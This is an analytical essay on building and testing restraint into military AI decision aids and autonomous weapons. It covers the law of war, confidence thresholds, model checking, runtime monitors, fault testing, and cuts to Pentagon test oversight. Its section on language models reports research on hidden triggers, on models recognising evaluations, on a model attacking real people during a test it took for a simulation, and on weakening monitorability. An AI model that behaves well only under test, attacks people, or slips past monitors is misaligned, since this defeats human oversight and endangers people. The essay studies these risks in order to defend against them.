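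Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a real case of a shared weakness. Maven's image recognition at first had representative training data only from the Middle East. When the US military tried to use it to monitor refugee movements in Ukraine, it was not useful until the developers added local satellite images. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that an enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Every copy of that model would respond to the same trigger.

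But copies of the same program can also share a blind spot and all hold fire during a real attack. Shared errors are therefore a better reason to use different programs and separate sensors than to default to restraint. They support restraint mainly where people or other weapons can still respond after the software fails to.

Restraint also gives people time to intervene. Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its proposed five-second minimum on research suggesting that people can grasp very little of a situation in under three seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving usefully up to about seven. The case for restraint is stronger for nuclear decisions because, as a panelist told the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, hours of delay could allow diplomacy.

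A unit cut off from headquarters may have no one who can intervene. This objection is strong for an unmanned weapon but weaker for a decision aid, which normally has a person at the screen even when every link is down.

### Could an enemy disarm a force by jamming it?

If weapons hold fire whenever they lose contact, an enemy can stop them from firing by jamming their communications. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants tighter limits on autonomous weapons, but it calls this vulnerability the strongest operational case for autonomy. It writes that autonomy can make the difference between a platform that continues its mission and "one that goes inert".

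The cost threshold is incomplete because it treats the chance of an attack as given. An enemy who learns the rule will attack when the rule favours the attacker. Suppose a unit's links fail by accident on 10 nights out of 1,000, and the enemy attacks on one night in the same period. If the enemy ignores the links, the chance of an attack on any night is 0.1 per cent, with or without an outage. But if the enemy always jams the links before attacking, there are about 11 nights with outages, one of which brings an attack, so the chance of an attack during an outage is about 9 per cent.

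A 9 per cent chance that an attack is under way is enough to justify waking the crew and preparing the ship's defences, if the threshold for those steps is 5 per cent. A rule that made the unit more passive in every way when its links failed would be a mistake. But a 9 per cent chance does not establish that any particular aircraft is the attacker, and it is far below the 99 per cent needed for the strike beside the flats.

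The best reply to the jamming objection is to base restraint on evidence and authority rather than on the state of the link. A battery can keep defending itself if its radar and transponder query still work and it has advance permission. A drone can also finish attacking a target that its operator has already selected, as American policy allows. Jamming then prevents only attacks that need new information or permission.

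An enemy could also exploit the opposite default. If weapons were free to fire after losing contact, the enemy could jam a crowded area and let the defenders shoot at their own aircraft. With a low threshold for firing, cheap decoys could draw out expensive interceptors. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that autonomy is most useful in the same conditions in which nobody can correct a mistake.

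These replies do not remove the disadvantage for attacking forces. A drone that reaches a jammed valley without a selected target has to leave a real launcher alone, and some of its missiles may later kill people. A government that adopts a restraint default should count those losses among the policy's harms.

### Casualties, deterrence and hidden warnings

Troops may die while an aid waits for better evidence. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series on the West Point-based law-of-war website Articles of War, the law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts worry that a duty to presume civilian status could make soldiers hesitate. They quote the late Hays Parks, a Pentagon lawyer and combat veteran, who thought such a presumption "shifts the burden entirely" onto the attacking force.

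A large *M* partly addresses this, since it lowers the threshold when troops are in danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation would exempt time-critical defences from its five-second rule. But the crews that shot down Iran Air 655, the Tornado and Flight 752 all apparently thought they faced an incoming threat, so a blanket exemption would have covered all three. A better rule would exempt crews from waiting but still require the aid to make instant checks, such as comparing a reported dive with the recorded altitude.

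Restraint might also weaken deterrence, because an enemy may attack if it expects no retaliation. Lowther's "dead hand" proposal rests partly on this fear. A force can retaliate later if enough of it survives, so the objection is most serious for a small force that one attack could destroy.

An overcautious aid could also hide a true warning. It can avoid this by applying its threshold only to the use of force and reporting weaker evidence separately. Reporting still needs its own threshold, far lower than the one for firing, because too many alerts cause alarm fatigue.

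### What the law says about doubt

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, already contains some rules on doubt. If there is doubt, Article 50 treats a person as a civilian, and Article 52 presumes that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as schools and houses, are not in military use. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

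The treaty contains both a hold-fire rule and an abort rule. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States has not.

Members do not read these rules as requiring certainty. According to Nasu and Watts, Britain applies the presumption only in cases of "substantial doubt", and Norway, in its military manual, weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking, which is close to comparing *F* with *M*. They also note that the presumption for objects does not cover means of transport, so it gives a missile crew little help with an unidentified aircraft.

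The presumption also depends on the decision-maker knowing that there is doubt. For example, an aid that read only the outdated entry for the school in Minab would have had no uncertainty to flag. Designers could help by keeping analysts' objections attached to the record.

Until July 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual rejected any legal presumption of civilian status. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) explains that commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. Commanders may still attack with "some doubt" if they act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce civilian harm. The Manual sets no fixed standard of proof, but it rules out speculation, such as treating someone as a target only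 because he is a man of military age.

The suggested precautions include checking no-strike lists, periodically reviewing old targets, observing the target with a drone and sending radio warnings. A unit without communications links may lawfully do less checking, because what is feasible depends on the circumstances. Designers can make more checking feasible by storing the no-strike list on a local computer, where it remains available when the network is down, though it will slowly go out of date.

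Michael Schmitt, another law professor at West Point, defended the revision in the same Articles of War series. He argues that attackers can justify more uncertainty when the target is more valuable and less when a mistake would do more harm. Attackers must also discount the target's value for the chance that the identification is wrong, that the weapon misses or that destroying the target doesn't achieve its purpose. *Uncertainty in the law of targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) had expressed this approach in formulas, but warned against applying them mechanically to targeting decisions.

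Nasu and Watts think the revision goes too far. Additional Protocol I presumes civilian status only in cases of doubt, whereas the Manual seems to make it the starting point for every attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already objected to the Protocol's presumption in a 1985 study, which James Schoettler quotes in *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (Articles of War, 2024). They feared that enemies would use it to accuse captured Americans of war crimes, and that guerrillas would benefit from it.

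A former military legal adviser noted in another Articles of War article that the Manual does not state how much certainty overcomes the presumption, so lawyers can't tell a commander when the evidence is sufficient. This is an even bigger problem for software, because someone has to choose a number if the aid uses a threshold, whereas an officer can make a judgement without one.

The rules also depend on people to apply them. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses Hegseth of deliberately weakening civilian protection by removing senior military lawyers and abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm. Schoettler notes that the Manual leaves the Pentagon free to change its interpretation of the law. A threshold built into an aid could remain in place when staff change, but officials could also change the threshold.

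### Fixed defaults and mission settings

No single confidence threshold suits every use, although building one into every aid would make testing easier and prevent a frightened crew from lowering it. Requiring 99 per cent confidence that a target is hostile would leave a ship almost defenceless against missiles, while requiring only 5 per cent would allow strikes on targets that were nearly always innocent.

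Alternatively, a commander could set the threshold before each mission, while the links still work. The table gives an example with invented costs.

| Mission | Relative costs | Threshold | What the aid does if its link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn troops to take cover | *M* = 100*F* | 1% | Keeps issuing warnings |
| Defend a ship in a closed area | *M* = 20*F* | 5% | Keeps recommending self-defence, using the ship's own sensors |
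| Protect a ship near a civil air route | *F* = 9*M* | 90% | Makes instant checks and reports any conflict to the crew |
| Strike a launcher near homes | *F* = 100*M* | 99% | Stops recommending new strikes |

A commander knows things the designers could not, such as whether airliners are flying nearby and whether another unit could deal with a missed target. The settings could also revert to a cautious default when the mission ends, much as the authority in Eisenhower's instructions lapsed once contact returned.

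Commanders may treat every mission as an emergency. A commander who assumes a very large *M* can always get a low threshold, and General LeMay's willingness to strike first suggests that this is a plausible worry. Settings can also cause confusion if two neighbouring ships treat the same aircraft differently, and commanders have to choose them before knowing what the mission will encounter.

Combining the two methods would avoid some of these problems. A government could fix a minimum threshold for each kind of irreversible force and let commanders raise it but not lower it. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a looser arrangement, in which commanders could waive its five-second rule for a mission if Congress received notice. The notice would leave a record, but it would probably come too late to prevent a mistake.

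Nasu and Watts ask whether a commander may free troops from the presumption of civilian status, or overcome it on their behalf. Setting a low threshold on an aid should not count as doing either. The officer who approves a strike would still need evidence about the particular target, which a threshold set in advance does not provide.

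## How could a default of restraint be tested and verified?

A government that sets a minimum threshold for using force must still check whether its software applies that threshold. Engineers can prove that the rules in a control program never permit a forbidden attack, and testers can rule out frequent failures by running thousands of trials. Neither method shows that the sensors have identified the target correctly. A rival government can find out much less, because it can't inspect the software and the owner can change it in minutes.

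### Statements that a test can contradict

To test a default of restraint, designers need statements that a single event could prove false. An instruction to "exercise restraint when in doubt" can't be tested this way because nobody can say what would violate it.

| Statement | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| While the link is lost, the drone never engages a target that no operator selected | One attack without a matching order |
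| The drone never starts an attack after noon or outside the valley | One attack at 12:01 |
| The aid never recommends a strike without showing the date of its newest evidence | One undated recommendation |
| The aid reports any object with at least a 5 per cent chance of being a missile within two seconds | One late or missing report |

The last statement is needed because an aid that was switched off would satisfy the other three. Without the time limit, the aid would only have to report "eventually", and no test could show that it had failed, since the report might still come.

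Each term also needs a definition. The link might count as lost after 15 seconds without commands, as on the Shadow, or immediately. An engagement could begin when a drone releases its bomb or, if the drone is itself the weapon, at the last moment when it can still turn away.

### Model checking

Once the rules are precise, a program called a model checker can try every possible sequence of events. Suppose a drone has four operating states. In Search it looks for targets, and in Hold it circles while it has no link. In Track it follows an object and attacks once the object is within range. Attack ends the mission. The table shows a first draft of the rules for the other three states.

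| Current state | Link drops | Link returns | Operator selects a target | Object comes within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Hold | No change | Track | No change |
| Hold | No change | Track | Impossible | No change |
| Track | No change | No change | No change | Attack |

A drone in Track continues when the link drops, because American policy lets it finish attacking a target that an operator has selected. The designer also made the drone switch from Hold to Track when it reconnected, so that it would not lose sight of anything promising it had found while circling.

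The checker has to establish that the drone never attacks a target that no operator selected, with or without a link. It therefore records whether an operator has made a selection, which gives at most eight combinations of state and selection. It starts in Search with no selection and tries every event:

1. If the operator selects a target, the drone moves to Track with a selection. If the link drops first, it moves to Hold without one.
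2. From Track with a selection, the drone can move to Attack, which the rule permits.
3. From Hold without a selection, a returning link moves the drone to Track, still without a selection.
4. If an object then comes within range, the drone attacks it, although no operator chose it.

The checker reports the shortest sequence of events that breaks the rule. Here, the link drops, the link returns and an object comes within range. A tester who cut the link, watched the drone circle and restored the link over an empty field would have missed the fault.

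The designer can correct the draft by making the drone enter Search when it reconnects. When the checker runs again, it finds only four reachable combinations: Search and Hold without a selection, and Track and Attack with one. No event leads from these four to a fifth, so the proof holds however many times the link drops.

Real programs are much larger. Thirty yes-or-no facts produce more than a billion combinations, and each additional fact doubles the number. Checkers can group similar combinations, but engineers usually have to simplify the model as well and may leave out a detail that matters.

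The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls a table like this one a "state transition matrix". It says that changes to the matrix may require new operational testing of the whole system, so correcting one cell could mean testing the drone again.

The proof covers only the table. If the tracking software jumps from the selected lorry to an identical one, the model still records a selection. If an enemy forges the operator's order, the model treats it as genuine. Engineers also have to show that the program in the drone matches the table they checked.

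### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a simple, separately checked program that watches a complex system and blocks forbidden actions. Before a drone releases a weapon, for example, the monitor could check that the drone has a valid order for this target, is inside the permitted area and is within the time limit. Engineers can model-check a program this small, but not a large neural network that recognises vehicles.

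Suppose the main software proposes a forbidden attack on one mission in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those proposals. If the two fail independently, a forbidden attack occurs once in a million missions. But both programs may get the drone's position from the same satellite navigation receiver. If an enemy shifts the reported position by three kilometres, both will place the drone inside the permitted area when it is outside. If 5 per cent of the forbidden proposals come from such shared errors, the rate rises to about one mission in 20,000.

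The monitor therefore needs its own sources of data. It could use a separate clock and an inertial sensor, which estimates position from the drone's movements and can't be jammed by radio. The inertial estimate drifts over time, so the monitor would compare it with the satellite position and block an attack if the two were too far apart. An enemy who faked the satellite signal could then prevent an attack but would find it much harder to cause one.

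Monitors are of limited use for decision aids. A monitor can block a strike recommendation based on a ten-year-old record, but it can't detect that a recent record is wrong. It also must not block warnings, so designers have to separate warnings from recommendations before they write the monitor's rules.

### Testing with deliberate faults

In fault injection, testers deliberately corrupt a system's messages or damage its equipment and watch how the system responds. American testers have good reason to do this, because the directive lists spoofing and decoys as well as jamming among the causes of failure.

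| Fault | Example of a test | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped message | Cut the command link and return link separately, then together | The drone follows its stored plan and shows which link has failed |
| Delayed message | Deliver a ten-minute-old sighting as if it had just arrived | The aid displays the sighting's true age |
| Contradictory messages | Report a dive while the radar records a climb | The aid shows the conflict and keeps its warning on the screen |
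| Forged message | Replay a genuine attack order from the day before | The drone rejects it |

Every order to the drone needs a serial number and an expiry time as well as encryption. Encryption alone would not stop the replayed order, because a recording of a genuine message is still correctly encrypted.

Delays can cause messages to arrive out of sequence. Suppose an operator sends an attack order and cancels it five seconds later, but the cancellation arrives first over a faster link. A badly designed drone would find nothing to cancel, discard the cancellation and then carry out the attack order. Serial numbers also solve this problem if the drone keeps a record of which orders the operator has cancelled.

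Whether a fault does any harm often depends on its timing. The Kanoya accident would make a good test case. Testers could repeat the climb many times, restoring the link at a different second in each run. The number of tests grows quickly, though. Four kinds of fault, ten kinds of message and 60 possible moments give 2,400 single faults, which can be paired in almost 2.9 million ways. Testers would have to run most of these in simulation and check its accuracy with a smaller number of real flights.

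The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Pentagon fielded Switchblade attack drones quickly under its Replicator programme. The drones underperformed in Ukraine because limited initial testing had left them unprepared for the sophisticated electronic warfare there.

### How many successful trials are enough?

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *n* is 3,000, this chance is just under 5 per cent, so 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. For other small values of *p*, the same confidence requires about 3/*p* trials without a failure.

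| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time at ten minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 57 years |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, and about 4,700 if one does. Even that rate might be too high. American forces struck 13,000 targets early in the war with Iran, and one error per 1,000 would have meant 13 wrong strikes.

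A thousand simulators running together could complete three million trials in three weeks, but the trials must be independent and representative. Three thousand runs with the same recording of a jammer may reveal little more than one run. If 1 per cent of real missions involve conditions missing from the tests, and the system fails on half of those, its real failure rate is at least 1 in 200, whatever the test results. An enemy who discovers such conditions will try to create them on every mission.

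Old test results also become weaker evidence after a software update. If engineers change the software after 3,000 successful trials, they need new trials or a good argument that the change could not have affected the result. The directive requires testing after such changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. A small monitor that engineers rarely alter makes this testing easier, because they can update the rest of the software without changing the part that blocks attacks.

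### Counting missed attacks

An aid that never gave a warning would pass every test for false alarms, so testers also have to include real attacks in their scenarios and count the ones the aid misses. The directive makes a similar point about weapons when it says that minimising failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

The mix of scenarios can determine which aid looks better. Suppose testers run 3,000 drills without an attack and 1,000 with one, and that a missed attack is 20 times as harmful as a false warning.

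| Aid | False warnings in 3,000 quiet drills | Missed attacks in 1,000 attack drills | Total harm in the drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Slow to warn | 3 | 120 | 2,403 |
| Quick to warn | 30 | 10 | 230 |
| Always warns | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

The aid that is quick to warn scores far better in the drills. But suppose that in real use there are 10,000 quiet situations for every attack. For each attack, the aid that is slow to warn then causes about 12 units of harm, 10 of them from false warnings, while the quick one causes about 100. A buyer who relied on a single score from the drills would have chosen the wrong aid. Testers should report the two error rates separately, so that commanders can apply them to their own circumstances.

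Testers need to count refusals separately, because an aid can reduce both kinds of error by declining to answer difficult questions. They also have to record when each warning arrived, since a correct warning that comes too late to act on counts as a missed attack. They should repeat all the measurements, including calibration, with the communication links working and with them down.

### Why language models are harder to certify

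A model checker can examine a table of rules, which a language model doesn't have. In the crisis experiments, a model often gave different answers to the same question, and rewording the question could change its answers further. Even if a model gave three thousand safe answers to one prompt, that would support a claim only about that prompt, not about the prompts tired officers will write in a war.

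Suppliers also replace their models often. A new version may perform better on average but worse in the few situations that matter for restraint. An update can also introduce a hidden trigger. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that the behaviour it sets off can survive standard safety measures, including red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to expose its faults.

A more unusual difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

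A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and Anthropic has some evidence that it sometimes does. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity while it worked through simulated situations. They connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

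The obvious danger with a military aid is that it recommends restraint in every drill but not in a war. Three thousand successful drills would not rule this out, because they would not represent wartime conditions.

A model can also mistake reality for a simulation, and this has already happened. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. A military model that had been through thousands of drills might mistake a real crisis for another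 drill. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think that nothing is real.

Testers can look for such effects by running each scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with untidy data recorded in real operations. Any difference between the answers reveals a problem. Matching answers are reassuring only if the model did not classify the second version as a test too, which it may have done given a suspicion rate of 96 per cent.

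A common safeguard is to have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. But AISI's tests, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), indicate that many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. This complicates Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal that the Pentagon keep models' reasoning as a record and buy models whose written reasoning accurately reflects how they reached an answer. The record would still be useful, but investigators could not assume that it was the full explanation.

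Giving testers access to earlier stages of development might help. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model can miss problems that arise earlier, and proposes giving them the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from this change, since it is an evaluator that wants the role. The argument still applies to armed forces, which often buy a finished model from a company that trained it for other customers.

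For restraint, designers can avoid much of the problem by keeping the language model away from the final decision. The model can summarise reports and suggest options, while a small conventional program enforces the limits on target, time and area. Engineers then have to certify only that program to show that the limits hold. The program does not protect an officer from persuasive bad advice that falls within the limits.

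### Who does the testing in the United States?

U.S. law requires American weapons to be tested under realistic combat conditions. The armed services run most of these tests, and an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees them. Congress created the office in 1983 because, as CBS News reports, lawmakers worried that the Pentagon had no clear and independent view of how its weapons performed.

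In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports on an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). The office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. It also removed 90 of the 173 programmes on its oversight list. Some of those had been cancelled or merged, but the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Hegseth expected the reorganisation to save $300 million a year and speed up weapons delivery.

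One of the resulting gaps was in electronic warfare expertise, which an overseer needs to judge whether a jamming test was realistic. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds that a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. The remaining staff told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Losing colleagues and taking on their work may have influenced this view, and GAO does not identify a weapon that failed as a result of the reduced oversight. But the staff are best placed to know which tests they no longer have time to examine.

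Oversight is thinnest for the fast-track programmes the Pentagon uses to field new technology. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's weapons testing office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026, and that its staff worried the services might use the fast track to avoid some tests. Outsiders have also lost a source of information. In August, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the office had removed all its public reports from its website, and that two members of Congress had written to demand answers.

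Despite the cuts, the directive still requires the services to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons realistically, whether or not the office oversees them. But it relies on the office to set standards for that testing and for collecting data once a weapon is in use. The directive does not cover decision aids. Under the 2026 defence act, a Pentagon team is due to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing aids before that framework is ready. They also propose simulated "military ranges" where testers could put aids under realistic pressure.

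The best case for lighter testing comes from Ukraine, which according to the Carnegie Endowment has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. The drones are cheap, and one soldier explained that "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it". Dropping a drone after it fails works for faults that show up quickly, such as a weak radio, but it would not work for a rare failure of restraint. A drone that attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 flights has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 trial flights without doing so, and withdrawing it after a wrongful attack would not undo the harm.

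GAO identified several possible remedies. Congress could consider whether to require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes, and whether the office has enough authority over its own staffing. The Pentagon could build its own store of test data instead of relying on a contractor's, and give the office more secure workspace. In a separate report, GAO made 13 recommendations about testing policy, including involving testers earlier, testing repeatedly during development and making more use of digital twins (detailed computer models of real systems). The Pentagon agreed fully with seven and partly with five. Involving testers earlier would help most with restraint, because a tester who sees the rules for lost links before the contractor writes the code can insist that they be written as statements a test could disprove.

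### Could a rival check?

A force testing its own drone can read the code, cut the communications links on a test range and examine the logs, but a rival government can normally do none of this. The owner has good reason to refuse access, since an inspector who learned exactly when the drone holds fire would also learn how to make it do so.

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't tell a restrained drone from an unrestrained one by looking at it. Even with access to the software, they would struggle to predict what a large neural network would do in a situation they had not tested. They could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching fingerprint at the next visit would show that the file had not changed, but not that the drone was running it or that the drone's owner would keep using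 it in a war.

American policy requires officials to verify, before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible for safety, but it also means a rival could not rely for long on an inspection of the software.

Other measures could still provide some evidence.

| Measure | What it could show | What it could not show |
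|---|---|---|
| Declaration that drones will not start new attacks after losing their link | What the government has promised, in words that others can hold it to | Whether the software matches the promise |
| Physical interlock, such as a removable part without which the weapon can't fire | That a particular drone was unable to fire when the inspector saw it | That nobody fitted the part afterwards |
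| Logs released after an incident | What the drone detected, received and did, if the log is genuine | What the owner left out |
| Exercise with foreign observers | That the drone can lose its link and go home without attacking | That it would run the same software in a war |
| Hotline for incidents | That the other side is willing to explain quickly | That the explanation is true |

A physical interlock is the strongest of these, because cheating requires someone to handle each weapon, and inspectors can put seals on the parts. It suits drones in storage or on patrol in peacetime. Once a war begins, the owner will fit the missing parts, after which the interlock gives the rival no assurance.

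Logs would be more convincing if the two sides agreed on their format beforehand and each entry contained a cryptographic hash of the previous one, so that later changes could be detected. The owner could still claim that the log was destroyed with the drone. Iran did not settle the questions about Flight 752 by releasing recordings, which shows how little an investigation can do without the owner's cooperation.

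When a government uses declarations or observed exercises to demonstrate restraint, it wants its rival to believe that its drones will not start a war by accident, but not that jamming will make them harmless. It could declare that a drone without a link will not choose new targets, while keeping secret how long the drone continues with a target it already has. An observed exercise would have to avoid revealing this too.

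A hotline avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't require either side to reveal its software. If a drone crosses a border after losing its link, its owner can give its position and stored route, which the other side can check on radar within minutes. The message has to reach the crew tracking the drone, though. Norway notified Russia before a 1995 rocket launch, but the notice didn't reach the Russian radar crew.
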